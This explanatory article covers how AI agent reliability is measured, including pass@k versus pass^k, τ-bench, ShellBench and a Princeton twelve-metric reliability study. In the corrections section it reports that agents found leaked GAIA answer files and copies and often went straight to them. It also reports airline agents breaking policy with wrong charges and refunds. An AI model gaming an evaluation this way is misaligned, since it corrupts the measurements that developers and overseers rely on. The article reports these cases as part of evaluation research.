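Kelly and colleagues named their exam in contrast to this expert test. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 times out of 16.

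The best five of the 18 models in the study answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right every time, they passed an average of 85.8% of question families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

Faisal gives Astra's single-attempt score as 97.8%. If Astra's errors had been spread randomly across its attempts, it would have been right 16 times in a row for only about 70% of families. It did much better than that, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. Another model with the same single-attempt score could have been far less predictable.

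It is less certain that the models were capable of every task they got right only some of the time. The best five scored 100% on a looser measure that counts a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, and Kelly and colleagues treat this measure as the capability ceiling. But a model that cannot count the mugs properly may guess, and if it chooses at random between three, four and five, it has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than it did on text, so some of the models may see poorly. Guessing cannot explain every success, however, because some questions ask for five colours in order.

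How the researchers chose the questions also affects what the scores mean. They first gave each candidate question to five models released before the exam, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. They also required that the question be easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The exam therefore contains far more tricky questions than a random collection of easy ones would, so the results don't show that Astra fails 7.6% of the simple questions people ask it. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the selection could also affect the ranking by favouring questions that expose weaknesses Google's and Anthropic's newer models have inherited.

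People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra's 97.8% is higher, although it also covers the variations. The human figure cannot be compared with Astra's 92.4%, because a person who has counted the mugs correctly once will probably give the same answer the next time. Comparing consistency would require people to answer the same families of questions repeatedly, preferably on different days.

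The exam's conditions also differ from those of everyday use. The models had no web search and could not run code, and each question was a single exchange. Kelly and colleagues chose single exchanges so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. This makes comparisons between models fair, but many people now use models inside products that can enlarge a picture or write a short program to count letters. Those products might do better than the models did on the exam, or worse if the extra steps introduce new errors.

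The exam is best understood as a search for faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from software engineering between testing to discover faults and testing to assess reliability. A tester looking for faults should choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble, while one estimating how often a system will fail in use should draw inputs that represent that use, even though this may uncover fewer new faults. On this view, a model has a usual performance only for particular users in particular conditions. Zhao allows that benchmark results can contribute to a reliability assessment if the questions match the intended use or someone can justify the connection. An accounts department that wants a model to read invoices would usually learn more from a few hundred of its own invoices, drawn at random, than from the same number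 of questions about coffee mugs and neon signs.

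## How is consistency over repeated attempts measured?

To measure consistency, a tester gives an agent the same task several times, with a fresh start each time, and counts the successes. Two scores summarise the counts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level and pass^k falls or stays level, so neither can be interpreted without knowing k.

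### Calculating the two scores

Testers often run each task more than k times and use all the runs. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The tester then averages each estimate over all the tasks. The formulas work by looking at every possible group of k runs. C(c, k) counts the groups in which every run succeeded, and C(n − c, k) counts those in which every run failed.

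Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs and the tester sets k = 2. The five runs make ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. One pair contains two failures and the other nine contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%.

Squaring the observed success rate of 60% is simpler and gives 36%, but doing so overestimates pass^2 on average. The counting formula does not have this bias. If an agent's true chance of success is 60%, its pass^2 is 36%, but the squared success rates from many batches of five runs would average about 41%, because a lucky batch raises the square by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

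### Why the average score is not enough

Of the two agents above that each score 60%, agent A always solves the same tasks, and agent B has a 0.6 chance on every task. Over eight attempts, agent A's pass^8 and pass@8 are both 60%. Agent B's pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%.

Nobody could work out these figures from the average score, because pass^k depends on the chance of success on each task. If that chance is pᵢ for task i and there are m tasks, then

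pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₘᵏ) / m

To compute pass^k, each task's chance of success is raised to the power k, and the results are averaged. This is usually larger than the average chance of success raised to the same power. The two are equal only when every task has the same chance of success, as for agent B. When the agent either always or never solves each task, pass^k equals the average score, as for agent A. An agent that averages 60% can therefore have a pass^8 between 1.7% and 60%. At an average of 99%, the range is 92% to 99%.

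Pass^8 is the chance of serving eight customers in a row without a mistake only if all eight want the same thing. If each customer brings a request drawn at random from a large set, each agent has a 1.7% chance of getting all eight right.

### τ-bench

Pass^k comes from research on customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it together with a benchmark developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. A shop cannot serve a customer eight times and keep the best result, so it needs an agent that succeeds every time.

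In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer and the agent under test plays the company's representative. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database of orders or flight bookings. The customer has an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, Davis wants the one that saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

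The researchers worded each instruction so that the policy allows only one correct final state of the database. In the correct state for Davis, the water bottle has been returned and nothing else has changed. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information, here 54.04 and 41.64. This check is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it can miss violations of the policy. For example, an agent still passes if it makes the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

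The simulated customer's wording changes from run to run. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, so the customer probably caused much of the variation. Their pass^k therefore combines consistency in the strict sense with the ability to handle the same request in different words, and a shop needs both. But a low score does not prove that the agent would have acted differently if it had received identical messages.

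GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, completed 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others. Its results were also far from agent A's pattern, in which pass^8 would have equalled the average.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. A wrong answer key makes a correct agent appear to fail every time, and an ambiguous description can make a careful agent appear inconsistent. Sierra has since included corrections from users in a new version, τ³-bench.

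By spring 2026, the leading models routinely exceeded 80% pass^1 on the retail, airline and telecom tasks, according to Sierra. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the top scorer on the telecom tasks, at 99.3%. With an average of 80%, pass^8 can be as low as 17%, but with an average of 99.3% it must be at least 94%.

The newer τ-knowledge tasks, which require agents to find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents, are much harder. When Sierra released them in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. After one successful attempt at a task, it therefore had about a 36% chance (9.3/25.5) of succeeding on the next three as well. By mid-May the best pass^1 had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres (2026), a co-creator of the newer τ-bench tests. On Sierra's tests of agents that speak with customers, the best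 score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Both improvements are in average scores, so they don't measure how much more consistent the agents became.

### Always, sometimes and never

Pass^k is the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solved on all k attempts, and pass@k is the share it solved at least once. Subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the share it solved on some attempts but not all, and subtracting pass@k from 100% gives the share it never solved.

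METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

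METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance on every task, about 97% of the tasks would have had both successes and failures. Fewer did, so most of the variation came from differences between tasks that take people similar amounts of time. Six successes in six runs don't prove that an agent always succeeds at a task, because an agent with a 90% chance of success will get that result about half the time.

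A much larger test used everyday requests. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, derived 100 tasks from more than 10 million requests that people had made to AI assistants, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The agent works in a folder that typically contains nearly 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 53,100 runs. (They left out one pairing of model and scaffold that would not work without modification.)

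On average, 44.4% of attempts succeeded. Pass@3 was 61.2% and pass^3 was 28.2%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a pass@1 of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. If Astra had had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would have been only 24.4%. The table breaks down these results and includes the two imaginary agents for comparison.

| | Attempts per task | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
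|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Agent B | 3 | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| ShellBench, average | 3 | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| GPT-5 near its time horizon | 6 | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because more attempts give an agent more chances to produce a mixed result. Still, none of the real systems comes close to agent B. Repeating a task often changes the result, but the result depends more on which task the agent receives.

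The grading probably makes the ShellBench agents look less consistent than they are. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that does identical work three times can therefore get a mixed result. Tasks also typically have seven or eight requirements, and an attempt that misses even one fails.

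Inconsistency can be much rarer. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software problems and write computer-checked proofs that the fixes are correct, ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times on 500 problems. When the model received a formal specification of what the program should do, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for only 4% to 6% of the problems. A precise specification leaves less room for different interpretations, and a proof checker always returns the same result for the same proof. Success rates also ran as high as 96%, which leaves fewer problems on which results can vary.

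A benchmark's overall score can be stable even when results on individual tasks are not, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over many tasks. In ShellBench, a typical combination of model and scaffold had a standard deviation of only two percentage points across its three rounds of attempts. A developer who got nearly the same score twice could easily conclude that the agent was consistent, even if a quarter of the tasks had changed from pass to fail or back.

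The remaining variation is still large enough to affect comparisons. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from three models and found that pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. On ShellBench, the top three models were only 1.1 points apart.

### A study of longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how consistency changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten models with publicly available weights attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 usable runs. In the simpler scaffold, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

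This is a fall in average success, not necessarily in consistency. Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" in terms of pass^k, but their main results are pass@1 and a partial score for completed subtasks. They also give GPT-4o's result on τ-bench as a "pass@8" of 25%, when they mean pass^8, since a model with a pass@1 of 61% could not have a lower pass@8.

Khanal and colleagues measure variability by dividing the variance of results on the longer tasks by the variance on the shorter ones. This ratio was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and as low as 0.26 for the weakest. They conclude that this kind of variability is a sign of capability, and advise people who need an agent for long tasks to prefer models with both a high ratio and a high success rate.

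The advice is a mistake, because the ratio follows almost entirely from the average scores. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is 50%. GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 90.7% of attempts at the shorter tasks and 72.7% at the longer ones. Those averages give a ratio of 2.35, close to the reported 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, the calculated and reported ratios are both 1.26. Strong models have high ratios because their scores started near 100% and fell towards 50%, while the weakest models' scores fell towards zero. A model that succeeded 94% of the time on both short and long tasks would have a ratio of 1, even though it would be a better choice than any model in the study.

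### Being consistently wrong

A model can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six AI models the same 300 pictures three times and asked them to follow tangled paths in each picture and name eight colours in order. When two of a model's attempts at a picture both failed, the answers were identical between 41.7% and 74.3% of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 46.5%. Two random sequences of eight colours would almost never match, so the models were making systematic errors.

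Majority voting will not correct errors that a model repeats across runs, and may make the user more confident in them. A monitoring system that only checks for disagreement between runs will also miss them.

Agreement between runs is nevertheless some evidence that an answer is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each and recorded the sequence of actions in each run. Accuracy was between 82% and 87%, depending on the model, on questions where the model used no more than two different sequences, and between 41% and 65% where it used four or more. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for the difficulty of the questions.

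A company could use Mehta's consistency measures to decide which answers a person should check first. It could not safely skip the rest, because 13% to 18% of an agent's answers were wrong even when it worked in nearly the same way every time. Given one randomly chosen failure and one randomly chosen success, the measures would correctly identify the failure 62% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

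One ShellBench task shows that a repeated failure can depend on the scaffold. The agent had to choose a restaurant that suited every dinner guest and name the files that supported its choice. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they did not name the required files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in eight of nine attempts in the Codex scaffold and one of nine in the OpenClaw scaffold. The model could evidently name the files, but rerunning it in Codex would usually have produced the same omission, so changing the scaffold was a better remedy than trying again.

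Some measures of consistency don't depend on whether the repeated result is right. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance. This correlation is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, but it would also be 1 for an agent that always solved the same 5% of tasks and never the others. Rabanser and colleagues' formula for consistency is also separate from accuracy.

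Such a measure is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a fault will recur when they try to reproduce it. But when it is used to rank agents, it can favor those that fail consistently. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to work out and rebuild electronic circuits, ran each of its 18 tasks twice and compared the scores. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max differed little between runs only because each model scored close to zero both times. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated successes. With two attempts, GPT-6 Astra's pass^k score was 27.8% when it had to work out a circuit's function itself and 38.9% when it had guidance about the function.

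## What did a twelve-metric test of agent reliability find?

AI agents have become more reliable over the past two years, but their reliability has improved less than their accuracy. This is the main finding of a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who presented the final version in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, for consistency and three other qualities that a success rate doesn't measure. Their evidence supports the finding, although one of their main scores partly measures accuracy, and some tests were too easy to show differences between the models.

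### Where the four dimensions come from

The researchers surveyed how engineers judge reliability in fields where a failure can kill people, including aviation, nuclear power, railways and cars. Four concerns kept recurring: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A reactor's protection system must be consistent, responding the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown. Aircraft sensors must be robust enough to keep working in extreme temperatures and turbulence. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability of each, which makes failures more predictable. To keep flights safe, aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse failures and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

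Rabanser and colleagues turned these four dimensions into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In their plain-language account, they explain that they chose the metrics before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. "Safety" in the study covers only how often an agent breaks the rules of an ordinary task and how much harm this could do, not deliberate attacks on the agent.

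### How the test worked

The agents attempted tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. The team took 165 questions from GAIA. Each requires an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and has a short answer that a program can check. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right. The team excluded the 24 airline tasks known to be faulty, leaving 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the models that allow it, which removes one source of random variation. They then repeated the tasks with three kinds of disturbance:

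- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- The tools returned the same information in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".
- Calls to tools failed at random, for example because a server timed out. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They also had GPT-4o check the record of each run for rule violations, such as changing a booking when the customer hadn't requested it.

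### Overall results

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. On Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, the 15 models' scores range from 0.69 to 0.87 when averaged across the two benchmarks. Their accuracy varies far more, from 16.7% to 80.0%.

Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web.

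The table compares three newer models with older ones from the same company. The Google figures come from Princeton HAL's *Provider* page on Google. The OpenAI figures come from HAL's *Benchmark* page on GAIA and its pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Older and newer model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
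|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.72 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.72 → 0.79 | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 |

Reliability rose in all six comparisons, so "almost none" is too pessimistic for these models. But accuracy improved more, even when each gain is measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its reliability score closed only about a fifth of the distance to 1. Accuracy also gained more by this measure in the other five comparisons, though only slightly more for Gemini Flash on τ-bench.

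Princeton HAL reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 does score higher than plain GPT-5.2, so the comparison is presumably with the version of GPT-5.2 that the team ran with medium reasoning effort. Most of the gain over plain GPT-5.2 comes from robustness, which rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Consistency rose only from 0.59 to 0.61.

The overall score makes differences between models look small because robustness to faults and robustness to format changes each count for a ninth of it, and most models score close to 1 on both. Consistency of outcomes, which pass^k measures, also counts for only a ninth, while an agent's statements about its own confidence count for a third. A user who mainly wants the same result every time would learn more from the separate scores.

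The researchers acknowledge that reliability may still be improving quickly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Consistency

For each task, the researchers calculate

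outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if the split is four to one and 0.04 if it is three to two.

The models' average scores across both benchmarks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 on τ-bench but 0.60 on GAIA, so a company cannot assume that an agent that handles flight bookings consistently will also do web research consistently.

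Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, partly because a model that repeatedly fails the same question also counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 0.84 for consistency on GAIA, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro make a fairer comparison, since their accuracy is similar. Google built Flash for speed and low cost, yet its outcome consistency was 0.84 to Pro's 0.83 on GAIA and 0.86 to 0.79 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. They did not test this explanation, and the difference could also arise because Flash is three months newer.

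Two other metrics measure whether an agent uses the same mix of actions on each run and whether it takes them in the same order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order, and the other models showed a similar gap. The researchers conclude that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary in when they take them.

The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the metric for the sequence of actions can penalise the same change more heavily than the metric for the mix. Suppose one run makes eight searches and then two file reads, and another makes six searches and then four reads. Both runs search first and then read, so only the mix differs. But the mix metric would give this pair at least 0.96, while the sequence metric would give it 0.80.

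The last consistency metric covers resources such as money, time and tool calls, and it falls as their use varies more between runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half its average use. On τ-bench it scored 0.84, which corresponds to about a sixth of the average. A company would find it much harder to budget for the web research than for the customer service.

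### Robustness

Each robustness score is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy with the disturbance / accuracy without it

The researchers cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better with the disturbance gets no extra credit. An agent scores 0.75 whether its accuracy falls from 80% to 60% or from 40% to 30%.

Tool faults had little effect on most models. On GAIA, 12 of the 15 scored 0.99 or 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues take this to mean that models handle technical failures well, but their test was milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. According to their pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so a fault would reach the agent in about 2% of calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have about a 65% chance of encountering no faults.

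GPT-5.2 is an exception that these faults do not easily explain. It scored 0.62 on GAIA, meaning it lost 38% of its successes. If the pseudocode matches what the team ran, the faults alone would explain that loss only if GPT-5.2 made more than 20 calls on a typical task and failed every time it met a fault. Something else, such as ordinary variation between runs, probably contributed.

Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than changing the format did. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 for rewording, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for format changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.86 for rewording, which means it lost about one in seven of its successes when the same questions were written in sloppier English. Newer models mostly scored higher than older ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69.

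Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that models cope with broken tools but do worse when questions are reworded. This may be partly because the fault test was mild and some of the reworded questions were worse than the originals. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the original information when rewriting, but the only content check they describe discarded rewrites shorter than ten characters. If a rewrite dropped a necessary detail, a wrong answer was not entirely the agent's fault.

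Rewording the tasks reduced several models' accuracy much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a slight misreading of a GAIA task can send an agent to the wrong websites, whereas an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few possible actions. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, with a perfect score on τ-bench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower on τ-bench (0.84) than on GAIA.

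### Predictability

An agent that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong helps its user decide which answers to check. The study measures two abilities this requires, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

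An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every task, its calibration is perfect, but its user can't tell from the ratings which 30% to check. Another agent might report 99% confidence on its successes and 95% on its failures. It is badly overconfident, but its user could find every failure by checking the answers rated 95%.

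| Older and newer model | Calibration, GAIA | Calibration, τ-bench | Discrimination, GAIA | Discrimination, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.72 |

Calibration improved in all six comparisons, while discrimination fell in five. Newer models fail less often, and their remaining failures may be harder to recognise. Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. They found the best calibration among Anthropic's Claude models.

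The predictability score that enters the overall total combines both abilities in a version of the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that claims 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

Predictability can rise without any improvement in self-knowledge. An agent that always claims 100% confidence loses 0 points on each success and 1 on each failure, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Its calibration also equals its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this pattern, with an accuracy of 80.8% on τ-bench, a calibration of 0.81 and a predictability of 0.82. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three figures were 59.0%, 0.60 and 0.60. From 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, predictability rose by 0.22, about as much as accuracy, while discrimination stayed near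 chance.

Gemini 3.5 Flash would have scored higher for its confidence estimates on GAIA if it had given its overall accuracy, 79.2%, as its confidence on every task. An agent that succeeds with probability p and always gives p as its confidence scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.84 at that accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80.

GPT-5.5's confidence ratings were more informative. On GAIA, it scored 0.80 for predictability with an accuracy of 62.8%. An agent with the same accuracy would score 0.63 if it always reported complete certainty, and 0.77 if it always reported 62.8% confidence. A user who had a person check GPT-5.5's least confident answers would catch more errors than one who had the same number of answers checked at random.

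All these results depend on asking the agent how confident it is. Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal calculations or train a second model to predict failures. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask the agent because most customers of commercial models can't see the internal calculations, and the alternatives add cost or require training data.

### Safety

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

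safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst violation in a task counts. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that the model broke a rule in 64% of cases, with an average severity of 0.70, for a safety score of 0.55. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.60, and scored 0.96. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

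Newer models usually broke rules less often than older ones, but their violations could still be serious. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had average severity scores above 0.60 on τ-bench, and even an average of 0.60 is possible only if some violations were in the most severe group.

The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would look excellent. They want users to treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset. But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of cases scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%.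 Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with refunds needs to see separately how often it commits violations and how severe they are.

### Corrections in the final version

Four readers noticed that the first version of the study used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. The formula divided the variance of the five results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But the researchers calculated the variance with a method meant for estimating the variance of a wider population from a sample, which made it 25% too large for this purpose. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the formula turned into zero.

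The old metric was in effect the share of tasks on which an agent always succeeded or always failed. That is still meaningful, but it scores four successes out of five the same as three. The new formula gives partial credit for mixed results, so it can raise a score but not lower it. The published range rose from 30%–75% before the correction to 55%–87% after it, although the set of models also changed.

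Princeton HAL also describes three ways agents could find the official GAIA answers. Each task's folder included a file with the answer, some folder names revealed that the task came from GAIA, and copies of the answers were available online. In many cases, agents went straight to a known copy. The team removed the answers and the revealing names and blocked the common websites, but a less common copy could still be available.

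Other faults had made the GAIA tasks harder than intended. Agents failed every task that involved an Excel file because a software component was missing, and they had no function for writing files. The leaked answers raised accuracy and the Excel fault lowered it, but both probably made agents look more consistent, since an agent that copies the answer always succeeds and one that cannot open the file always fails. GAIA results from the first version are therefore not comparable with the final ones.

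Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks affected predictability most. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 for predictability on all 50 tasks and 0.78 on the remaining 26.

### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, and products such as Claude Code might produce different results. They used GPT-4o to judge safety, and it can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more reliable than they would be in use, because developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

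The τ-bench accuracy scores are quite uncertain because they come from only 26 tasks. If those tasks represent a wider range of airline requests, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Running the same tasks more times would hardly reduce this error, because most of it comes from which tasks are in the set. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1%, and the 2.6-point gap is too small to show which model is better.

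The results are also becoming dated. In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, even though the team has paused additions to a separate accuracy leaderboard to focus on reliability, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or for the GPT-6 models that did best on ShellBench and Humanity's First Exam.

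## How does the chance of success change as tasks get longer?

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete the task 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

Real tasks often break both conditions. An agent that introduces a fault into a program can run the tests, notice the fault and repair it. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes 90% of the 100-step tasks. Mistakes also cluster in the tasks that an agent finds hard. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right in the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57%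 of the tasks.

Success rates fall much more slowly than simple compounding would predict. Khanal and colleagues found that agents completed 76.3% of the shortest tasks and 52.1% of the longest. If a two-hour task were 24 five-minute tasks in a row, each with a 76.3% chance of success, agents would have completed about 0.2% of the longest tasks.

### When the plan is supplied

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly, or makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that isolates the third kind of failure. Each model was given a list of words with a number beside each one. On every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The list supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the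 model only had to carry out each step correctly.

Models that were almost perfect on the first turn still went wrong as the turns accumulated. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even where both had started with near-perfect accuracy. This is the illusion in the title. If p is the chance of getting a step right and the steps are independent, the number of steps an agent can complete with an overall success rate of s is

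n = ln(s) / ln(p)

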